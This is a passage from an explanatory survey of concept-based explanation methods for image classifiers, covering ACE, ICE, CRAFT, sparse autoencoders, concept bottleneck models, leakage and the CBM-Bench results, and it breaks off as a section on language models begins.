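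Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the concepts by adding and removing them in 1,000 new photographs. The five most important concepts were enough to recover about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly.

The researchers also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes they studied, and more than 40 per cent for over half the classes. Guessing would succeed once in a thousand tries. The network can therefore often recognise a class from its parts without their usual arrangement, so a list of parts reasonably describes what it uses.

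ACE sometimes returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The network may represent these surfaces differently, or the clustering may have split a single concept. Ghorbani and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct.

### Concepts that add up

In clustering, a segment that shows both fur and grass has to go into one cluster or the other. ICE, the method that Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, proposed, lets concepts mix. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation:

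A ≈ UW

Each row of A holds the activations at one place in one photograph. Each row of W is the direction of one concept, and U lists how strongly each concept is present at each place. The algorithm searches for the nonnegative U and W that minimize the squared difference between A and UW.

Suppose the direction for fur is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for grass is (0, 1, 2). A place with activations (4, 3, 2) then contains two units of fur and one of grass, because 2 · (2, 1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2). Clustering would probably label the place "fur" and omit the grass. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way of factorising data, allows negative strengths, so its result might include minus two units of grass, which is hard to picture.

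ICE works on the last convolutional layer, after which the networks tested only average the activations over all positions and apply a linear function. Each concept therefore contributes its average strength times a fixed weight to the class score. These contributions and a constant add up to the score, apart from whatever UW fails to reproduce. At an earlier layer, a concept's weight could change from one photograph to the next.

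Zhang and colleagues tested the concepts on 157 people. Each question showed a photograph with one concept highlighted, and participants had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Network and photographs | Non-negative factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
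| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Non-negative factorisation beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA reproduced the networks' predictions best, with non-negative factorisation close behind and clustering last, so the concepts that preserved the most information were the hardest to recognise. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people were nonetheless about as confident with PCA as with the other two methods.

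Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had already made completeness part of the search itself. A set of concepts can contain many that matter to a class and still be too small to explain the predictions. Their method adjusts the concept directions to maximise

log P(correct class given the concept scores) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

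Closeness is the average similarity between each concept and the image patches nearest to it, and overlap is the average similarity between different concepts. The first term rewards completeness, while the others favour coherent, distinct concepts. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The method needs class labels but not concept labels.

Yeh and colleagues tested the new method on artificial images containing up to fifteen kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Eight people per method looked at the patches nearest each discovered concept and said which shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE. The test favours a method trained to predict the labels, because the shapes counted as correct are the ones that predict them.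 PCA and k-means had only indirect information about which shapes mattered, through the network's activations.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 distinct concepts, some of which were shared by several classes. Grass, for instance, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ACE would have had to find grass separately for each animal.

The same researchers also divided the credit for completeness among the concepts, using a score called ConceptSHAP. To compute a concept's score, they add the concepts one at a time in every possible order and average how much completeness rises when that concept is added. In the earlier odd-or-even example with three bits, completeness rises from 0 to 1 only when the last bit is added. Each bit comes last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3.

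### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

ICE's last layer makes contributions easy to add up, but it may be a poor place to find distinct concepts. A classifier has to group all photographs of a class together before its output, so different things in those photographs can end up with similar activations. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed returning to an earlier layer whenever a late concept is unclear.

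CRAFT first factorises the activations of image crops at a late layer, much as ICE does. If one concept seems to mix a parachute's canopy with the sky, the user takes the 10 per cent of crops in which that concept is strongest. CRAFT then factorises the activations of those crops at an earlier layer, where canopy and sky may still be separate.

Fel and colleagues tested the resulting sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. Participants saw five crops from one class and picked the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 74.8 per cent for the sub-concepts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent, which was significant.

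In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept and chose the group it fitted better. Participants in each audience chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. We would expect some preference for it, because a crop usually fits better in a smaller group of similar crops. Splitting the same crops at the late layer would show how much of the improvement comes from using an earlier layer.

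CRAFT also ranks concepts differently from TCAV. It multiplies each concept's strength by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the variation in the output each concept causes, alone or together with others. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in CRAFT's order changed the class score faster than removing them in TCAV's order. When a ResNet-50 classified an image of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow.

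Another test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. The score is the accuracy of people who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of people who did not, so 1 means no benefit. The last column gives the best score among six methods that only highlight important pixels.

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heatmaps | ACE | Best pixel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
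| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Type of leaf | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people a great deal on the first task, which was to spot a bias in the network, and a little on the second. On the fox task, people who were shown concepts did worse than people who were given no explanation, possibly because the two kinds of fox share most of their parts. Concepts such as ears and fur would then be little help in understanding how the network tells them apart.

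### How concepts combine from layer to layer

CRAFT can find sub-concepts in an earlier layer but does not measure how much each contributes to the later concept. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, added this step and applied it to whole networks. Their method has three stages:

1. At the highest layer of interest, divide each photograph into segments whose activations are similar. At each lower layer, divide those segments further.
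2. At every layer, cluster the segments from 50 photographs of one class. Each cluster that survives pruning is a concept.
3. For an earlier and a later concept, find the direction of the earlier one with a linear classifier, as in TCAV. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step in that direction brings the activations closer to the later concept's centre.

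In a VGG-16 classifying tow trucks, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in one middle layer fed into a concept for "wheel on the road" in the next. The last layer had one concept for the truck and another for everything around it.

The segments come from the network's activations, so their size changes with the layer. In ResNet-50, they grew from an average of 4 per cent of the picture in the first of four stages to 48 per cent in the last, whereas ACE's segments covered about 2 per cent throughout. To check that the concepts affected predictions, Kowal and colleagues suppressed their directions, which lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random ones.

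The table shows averages per class for two ResNet-50s, one trained on class labels and the other on images with captions (CLIP).

| Stage | Concepts, class labels | Concepts, CLIP | Link strength, class labels | Link strength, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The number of concepts falls towards the output. In an analysis of every layer in three other networks, the count peaked at about 20 some 30 to 40 per cent of the way through, then fell to about two, typically the object and its background. The three networks differ in design and number of layers, so their shared pattern shows how the count varies with a layer's relative position but provides no evidence about total depth.

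The method accounts for some of the decline. Each lower layer subdivides the segments from the layer above, so earlier layers have more and smaller segments to cluster. Subdivision cannot explain why the count rises over the first third of a network, but the threshold for pruning clusters also varies between layers. The count also covers only one class at a time, and a last layer with two concepts for tow trucks must have others for the remaining 999 ImageNet classes. The result fits CRAFT's premise that photographs of one class merge, but it does not show that late layers contain fewer concepts overall.

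Convolutional networks and transformers combined concepts differently. In the convolutional networks, the number of links per concept fell in later layers, while in the transformers it stayed about the same until the last layer. The transformers' final concepts also varied more in how strongly they affected the class. In the tow-truck example, more than half of the late concepts in a ResNet-50 showed background, compared with one in a transformer. Networks trained without labels, or on pictures with altered textures, had fewer early concepts, probably because their training made colour or texture less useful.

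Conclusions about link strength depend on which layers the analyst compares. Links between four widely spaced layers were generally stronger near the output. Links between neighbouring layers weakened towards the end of VGG-16, dropped sharply just before the end of MobileNetV3 and stayed steady in MViT, a transformer. Comparing every layer took an average of 36 hours per class, against 15 minutes for four layers.

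### Sparse autoencoders and what completeness guarantees

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually explain one class with a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of features from a large and varied collection of images. It is still closely related to the older methods, since all of them rewrite activations as a sum of directions multiplied by strengths. They differ mainly in which strengths they allow:

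| Method | Strengths allowed |
|---|---|
| k-means | 1 for one concept and 0 for the rest |
| PCA | Positive, negative or zero |
| Non-negative factorisation | Positive or zero |
| Sparse autoencoder | Positive or zero, with only a few above zero at once |

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, used this shared form, which earlier work had described, to prove a guarantee for all four methods:

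completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between a layer's activations and the version rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is how far the network's output moves when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The completeness error is the error that remains when the best possible function predicts the output from the concepts. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. If the reconstruction error is 0.5 and L is 4, the fidelity error cannot exceed 2.

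The new measure compares the concepts with the network's own output, including its mistakes, whereas the completeness ratio of Yeh and colleagues measures how well the concepts predict the true labels.

In tests on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final linear layer and about a tenth of it one step earlier. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affected the output. New functions trained to predict the output from the concepts reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent, so the original network was already using the reconstructed activations nearly as well as possible.

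The guarantee, like the older ratio, does not show whether people can understand the concepts, as Kůr and colleagues stress. PCA's results in the ICE study are an example.

The framework also clarifies a disadvantage of using earlier layers. If the rest of the network is linear, as it can be after a late layer, and the method rebuilds activations as a weighted sum, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt activations. This may not hold at earlier layers, where the rest of the network is usually nonlinear. However, earlier layers may separate concepts that late layers have merged.

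### Do the features form real hierarchies?

Thousands of features are hard to browse, so researchers have tried to arrange them from general to specific, with "tennis racket" below "tennis". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder on this task, trained on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. The levels of these hierarchies reflect how general a concept is and do not correspond to the network's layers.

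For all but one type, the researchers made feature B the parent of feature A if B was usually active whenever A was. They then checked whether child features were more specific, whether children of the same parent were similar, and whether the strengths of parent and child were consistent with each other.

In the standard Top-k version trained on CLIP, about a third of the features formed a hierarchy, mostly with two levels. The lower features were usually more specific, and those with the same parent were similar. Their activations were less consistent because of a problem called absorption. A picture of a tennis racket should activate both "tennis" and "tennis racket". But training limits the number of active features, so it can be more efficient for the "tennis racket" feature to represent the general meaning too, while "tennis" stays inactive. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual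 form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens.

One of the alternatives must reconstruct its input well both with a few features and with more. It produced five or six levels, with about a third of its 3,341 linked features at the third level or below, but only the first two levels differed clearly in generality. Another type imposed a fixed two-level hierarchy during training. Its parent and child features were active together as intended, but the children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

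Some of the hierarchies that emerged on their own were sensible. Under "birds", for example, chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs, although angels also appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another group joined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and English uses "pool" for both swimming and billiards. The measures of specificity and similarity depend on which images a network represents as similar, so a good score does not guarantee that a person would accept the hierarchy. However, the researchers checked some of the measures against ImageNet's established category hierarchy.

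### Human choices and repeated runs

These methods don't need labelled examples of concepts, but people still choose the images, the layer and usually the number of concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers before choosing mixed_8, which they judged the best compromise between textures and objects. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to layer mixed4c and 10 clusters per class instead of 25, and lets users change both. Yeh and colleagues start near the output and move back until they reach a layer the user is happy with. GCExplainer, the version of ACE for graphs, leaves similar decisions to its user.

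How to divide the images is another choice:

| Method | Pieces of image | Layer | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments cut at three sizes | One late layer | 25 per class before pruning |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | Patches | Chosen by the user | 70 for all the animals, 53 without duplicates |
| ICE | Places in the layer's activation map | The last convolutional layer | 10 per class in the human study |
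| CRAFT | Random crops | A late layer, then earlier ones | Set by the user |
| Visual Concept Connectome | Segments based on activations | Any set of layers | Up to 25 per class and layer |

The Visual Concept Connectome uses a statistical rule to automatically set the number of segments for each photograph. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule could produce different concepts, though they found that theirs consistently gave meaningful segments.

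A factorisation can have more than one solution even when every setting is fixed. For example, suppose three patches have activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce all three exactly. So do (2, 1) and (1, 2), because a third of each adds up to (1, 1). Each unit is its own concept in the first solution, while both concepts mix the units in the second, and nothing in the data favours either solution. Fel and colleagues note that such factorisations are generally not unique. The usual algorithm also stops at the first solution that small changes cannot improve, so its starting point can affect the result.

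Few studies test directly whether the same concepts appear each time a model is trained. Grandien and colleagues trained their autoencoders three times and found hierarchies of similar size. The standard version averaged 2,120 linked features, with a standard deviation of 42. They conclude that the structures are not sensitive to the training run, but hierarchies of similar size could still contain different concepts.

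Colin and colleagues' comparison of two runs, mentioned earlier, is more direct evidence that many features do not recur. Only about half of the features from CLIP and DINOv3 in one run had a close match in the other.

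## Classifiers built on given or discovered concepts

Most of the methods so far look for concepts in a network after training, and the network may not rely on the concepts they find. A concept bottleneck model has to rely on its concepts, because it first predicts which ones an input contains and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. A person can therefore read the concepts behind a decision and correct any that are wrong. The first such models required people to label every concept in the training data. More recent models take concepts from a language model or discover them in an image encoder, which saves labelling but makes the concept names less reliable. Names can also be unreliable when people label the concepts, because training can make a concept's score include information unrelated to its label.

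### Concepts first, then the decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and applied it to modern networks. Their model has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into a score for each of k concepts, and the second, f, turns those scores into a prediction:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

An ordinary classifier becomes a bottleneck model if one of its layers has exactly k units, one per concept. Joint training then minimises the following sum over all training images:

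L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y is the error in predicting the label y, L_C is the error in predicting concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. One can also train f and g independently, with f learning from the true concept labels instead of g's predictions.

An invented example with two species and two concepts shows how a correction works. Let f calculate these scores:

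red-winged blackbird = 1 · black wings + 4 · red shoulder

crow = 2 · black wings − 2 · red shoulder

For a photograph of a red-winged blackbird in shadow, g gives "black wings" 0.9 but "red shoulder" only 0.1. The blackbird scores 1.3 and the crow 1.6, so the model predicts "crow". A birdwatcher who can see the red patch sets "red shoulder" to 1. The blackbird then scores 4.9 and the crow −0.2, so the prediction changes to "red-winged blackbird" without retraining.

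Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, the collection of bird photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species. The joint model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the test birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network and 24.0 per cent for the independent version. They also used the models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The joint model's typical error on this task was slightly smaller than the ordinary network's, 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Training on concept labels also made the concepts easier to read from the network. The bottleneck models got about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9 per cent wrong.

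The researchers simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became much more accurate, but this required correcting several groups of concepts. The independent version benefited most, because its f had learned from true values.

These early results are an optimistic estimate of what people could achieve, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and Koh and colleagues had used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. Corrections could also fail. In an X-ray model trained with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

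### Leakage

Corrections can do harm when a concept's score carries information beyond its name, a problem known as leakage. Imagine four equally common species, two of which have striped wings, and a network that gives "striped wings" these scores:

| Species | Striped wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.6 |
| C | No | 0.4 |
| D | No | 0.1 |

Every score is on the right side of 0.5, so the concept is 100 per cent accurate. But the score also identifies the species, which stripes alone cannot do. If a person looks at a bird of species B, confirms that it has stripes and sets the score to 1, f will probably change its prediction from species B, which is correct, to species A.

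Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

CTL_j = max(0, [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the label. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. The true stripe label narrows the options to two species, which provides 1 bit, while the network's score provides 2 bits. The CTL is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

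Leakage can be undetectable from accuracy alone. On a small artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models with concept accuracies of 0.993 and 0.995 and task accuracies of 0.990 and 0.991. When they replaced all concept scores with true values, the first model did as well as a decision function trained on true values, while the second fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Increasing λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and models often failed to learn the task when λ was above about 10.

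Another test retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that LF-CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model, leaks strongly because its decision function uses class information contained in the continuous concept scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a strange example of hidden content, in which a model predicts that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

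The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to yes or no before the decision. Researchers call models that do this "hard" and models that pass on continuous scores "soft". In a hard model, species A and B both get a 1 for stripes, so nothing can leak through the exact score, but the model can't tell A from B unless another concept separates them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, because people rarely label every concept a task requires. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles however well it predicts the other concepts. The paper proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when every concept has its true value, so that corrections still help. Even then, a person can't tell from the list of concepts why the model decided as it did. Espinosa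 Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete set of concepts. But a hard model's low accuracy at least shows that concepts are missing, whereas a leaky model can predict well enough that its list looks complete.

### Doing without concept labels

Labelling is expensive because the cost grows with the number of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB dataset. CUB was not designed for this purpose, and its labels are noisy and incomplete. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts that don't need labels.

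LF-CBM and a similar method, LaBo, get their concepts from a language model. They give it the class names, collect the visual properties it generates, and use CLIP to score how well each property fits an image. The concepts can include only properties that the language model associates with those names.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts from unlabelled images instead. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how well each description picks out its own image from a large batch. Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the high-scoring ones. After ten rounds of training on photographs of plants and animals, Xiang and colleagues froze the model and used its concepts on eight datasets, using class labels only to train the final classifier. On CUB, the classifier was 85.1 per cent accurate, compared with 77.6 for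 LaBo and 64.6 for LF-CBM. The methods used the same models to propose and score concepts, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, it does not test for leakage, and S²COPE's classifier also takes continuous CLIP scores as input.

The new concepts revealed that coloured calibration patches appeared beside benign lesions in a collection of skin photographs, a fault that a list based on class names might have missed. When Xiang and colleagues removed the training images identified using these concepts, the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9 to 59.9 per cent.

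The other way is to discover concepts in an image encoder and name them afterwards. DN-CBM ("discover-then-name") trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations and uses its 6,144 features as the concept layer. It names each feature after a word with a similar CLIP embedding. DCBM instead gets its concepts by clustering image segments. Both add a classifier to the methods of the previous section, so the classifier's decisions depend on the features whether or not their names fit.

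### CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared models built on labelled concepts with models built on discovered ones, using measures beyond accuracy. The datasets were CUB, PartImageNet (40 concepts for 158 classes) and a subset of Pascal-Part (89 concepts for 20 classes). The last two have labels for parts, such as "quadruped head" or "wheel", and outlines of where each part appears.

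#### Models with labelled concepts

All six models with labelled concepts use a ResNet-50, and the results are averages over three training runs. AR-CBM predicts concepts one after another, and the two SCBMs model which concepts tend to occur together. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, and MCBM adds noise to the concept layer during training. The table gives the accuracy of their final decisions.

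| Model | Type | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | Hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| SCBM, amortised | Hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| SCBM, global | Hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Original bottleneck | Soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | Soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| MCBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 without concepts | None | 73% | 77% | 89% |

Concept accuracy was 95 to 99 per cent, except in MCBM, where it was 72 per cent on CUB and 77 per cent on Pascal-Part.

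On PartImageNet, soft models scored far higher than hard ones. All quadrupeds have the same few labelled parts, so a list of parts can't separate one species from another. A classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12 per cent. The soft models scored 71 per cent or more, so most of their success must come from information that the labels don't contain. CTL measurements confirmed that the soft models leaked and that the hard models hardly did. Because CTL measures one concept at a time, it can understate leakage when many small leaks add up.

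The hard models were less accurate even on Pascal-Part, which has far more concepts than classes. Missing concepts may not be the only reason, because Alshami and colleagues also found hard models difficult to train.

High concept accuracy also did not guarantee that a model based its predictions on the right visual evidence. One test used artificial pictures of birds in which one attribute had replaced another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and correctly marked the old one as absent 50 to 61 per cent of the time. They had probably learned to identify the species first and then predict its usual attributes, even though the concepts are supposed to explain the species prediction. CUB's labels encourage this because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels.

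Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence for a concept lay inside its outline. With their main method for locating evidence, the models averaged 26 to 40 per cent on CUB, 11 to 17 per cent on PartImageNet and 6 to 7 per cent on Pascal-Part. High scores are harder to reach for small parts. A bird's beak in Pascal-Part covers 0.7 per cent of the picture on average, so evidence spread evenly over the picture would score about 0.7 per cent. Another method gave scores of 53 to 68 per cent on CUB and ranked the models differently, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing between models.

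The benchmark does not measure what happens when people correct concepts. It estimates the danger with a formula:

risk = CTL + (1 − share of evidence inside the outline) + (1 − purity)

Purity is high when each labelled concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. Hard models had lower risk but also lower accuracy than soft models. On Pascal-Part, the formula's middle term is between 0.93 and 0.94 for every model, so the ranking depends almost entirely on leakage and purity. The formula may be a sensible warning, but nobody has shown that it predicts which corrections will fail.

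Skirzyński and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit directly. One of their measures is the accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. Another applies when a model passes uncertain cases to a person:

work saved = share of cases decided − average share of concepts a person checks

If a model can decide 40 per cent of cases by checking a tenth of the concepts, it saves 30 per cent of the work. Small errors also accumulate. A model that checks a completed sudoku has to confirm 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If it gets each concept wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, it will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24 per cent, of valid boards.

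#### Models with discovered concepts

Leakage, purity and the outline test all require labels, so Alshami and colleagues judged discovered concepts by other measures. For each concept, they took the 15 images that activated it most and used DINOv2 to represent the parts of each image that caused the activation. If these representations formed clearly separate clusters, they counted the concept as visually polysemantic. Coherence is the average similarity of such representations across all images with the concept. The table gives results on 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

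| Model | Source of concepts | Image encoder | Polysemantic concepts | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | Sparse autoencoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| MSAE | Nested sparse autoencoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| CFM | Nested sparse autoencoder | DINO-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| DCBM | Clusters of image segments | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| SALF-CBM | Concepts located with CLIP | ResNet-50 | 65.2% | 0.160 |

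The two nested autoencoders, which must reconstruct their input with few features as well as with many, did best overall on the new score. But they were among the most polysemantic on an older score, which is based on a language model's descriptions of the same kind of evidence. In a study with 45 people, human judgements correlated more strongly with the new score (0.51) than with the older one (0.18), though much of the variation remained unexplained.

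Most of these comparisons are unfair because the methods use different encoders. SALF-CBM's poor result could come from its ResNet-50 encoder as easily as from its method. The fairest comparison is between DN-CBM and MSAE, which both have 6,144 features and use ViT-L/14. MSAE, the nested version, was clearly less polysemantic.

Comparisons between discovered and labelled concepts are even less fair. DN-CBM was 96.2 per cent accurate on Pascal-Part, compared with 83 per cent for the best model with labelled concepts. But the ResNet-50 with no concept layer reached only 89 per cent, so a stronger encoder could account for DN-CBM's whole lead. Even the same method's accuracy can vary widely between studies. LF-CBM scored 64.6 per cent on CUB in Xiang and colleagues' tests and 80 per cent in another group's comparison. Measuring what labels contribute would require training both kinds of model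 on the same encoder.

DN-CBM had an average of about 615 active concepts per image and CFM about 90, far more than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested as a limit for readability. But removing a few important concepts sharply reduced accuracy in most of the models, so a short list may still account for much of a decision. CFM's accuracy fell more gradually on two of the three datasets because its evidence was spread over more concepts.

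### Sub-concepts inside labelled ones

Hybrid models are meant to combine the reliability of labels with details that the labels leave out. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first train a CEM on broad labels such as "contains vegetables". The CEM's list of numbers for that concept may also distinguish onions from carrots, although nobody labelled either. A sparse autoencoder extracts these distinctions as features, and each feature provides a new label for the images that activate it. The researchers then train a second model, HiCEM, on both the broad and the new labels.

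This method depends on leakage. If the CEM's numbers for "vegetables" encoded only whether vegetables were present, the method could not find onions in them. Hybrids expose and name the extra information, which seems better than ignoring or removing it.

To test the discoveries, Hill and colleagues held back labels for concepts they expected to find. They paired each held-out concept with the discovered feature that matched it best, if the match was good enough. The score is how often the model ranks an image with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The control has HiCEM's structure but no discovered labels. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) later extended the method to several levels with Deep-HiCEM, which can divide "apple" into "red apple" and "green apple".

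| Dataset | Control | HiCEM | Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Artificial kitchens, first version | 0.75 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Artificial kitchens with ingredient varieties | not tested | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The discovered labels helped on every dataset where the researchers ran the control. But the scores average only the matches above 0.7, leaving out any of the autoencoders' thousands of features without such a match. The results show that many expected concepts are among the features, but give little evidence of how many of the other features are meaningful. The control's high scores also suggest that picking the best match can raise scores even for untrained sub-concepts.

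For ImageNet, which has no such labels, Hill and colleagues named the features automatically with CLIP and asked 20 people to check the names. In 68 per cent of answers, people judged the name to be the same as the broader concept or an example of it, compared with about 4 per cent for random words. When asked whether an image showed what its new label described, they answered yes 55 per cent of the time and no 39 per cent. Most names were therefore roughly right, but the labels would often mislead someone relying on them for individual images.

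The extra detail reduced accuracy only slightly. The CEM identified 76 per cent of the birds, HiCEM 74 per cent, and Deep-HiCEM 73 per cent.

Simulated corrections of the discovered concepts usually made HiCEM more accurate, although some had no effect and a few made it slightly less accurate. On the bird and kitchen data, the corrections helped HiCEM more than they helped a CEM with the same concepts. However, when a person confirms one sub-concept, HiCEM sets the others under the same broad concept to zero. This could cause errors in a kitchen that has both onions and carrots, because confirming onions sets carrots to zero.

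Corrections also improved Deep-HiCEM in many cases, but some lowered its accuracy, particularly in the kitchens with ingredient varieties. This is worrying because knowing the variety should help identify the recipe there, since apple crumble requires one variety of apple and salad uses the other four. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. If a feature called "red apple" responds to something slightly different, f learns to use that instead, and a correct answer about red apples misleads it. Corrections to the broad, labelled concepts worked as well in Deep-HiCEM as in HiCEM.

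### Labels against discovery

The table compares bottlenecks that use only labelled concepts with those that discover concepts and name them afterwards. HiCEM and Deep-HiCEM combine the two, so the evidence on naming and correcting their sub-concepts appears under discovery.

| | Labelled concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what people thought to label. The true labels in PartImageNet support about 12 per cent accuracy. | Thousands of features, including patterns nobody listed, but some have no clear meaning. |
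| Annotation | The cost rises with every added concept. CUB models use 112 labels per bird. | No concept labels for training, though people still have to label the classes and check the concepts. |
| Naming errors | People choose the name, but the score can leak other information or just reflect the species. | The name is a guess. People rejected 39 per cent of the image labels they checked for HiCEM. |
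| Correction by people | Simulated corrections helped with birds and X-rays, but leakage can make a true correction harmful. | Someone has to understand the feature first. Simulated corrections often helped, but some lowered accuracy. |

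## Labelled directions against discovered features in language models

One way to detect when a language model is dealing with baseball, or to make it bring baseball into its answers, is to collect texts about baseball and fit a direction to the activations, as TCAV does with pictures of stripes. Another is to search an SAE's dictionary for a feature whose description mentions baseball. Several teams compared the two approaches in 2025, and the labelled directions usually performed better. Defenders of SAEs replied that the proper use of SAEs is to find concepts nobody had thought to label. The evidence for that use is better, but since 2026 SAEs have had rivals there too, namely an agent that searches stored activations and models that describe activations in words.

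### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest labelled method needs no training. It takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't:

w = average with the concept − average without it

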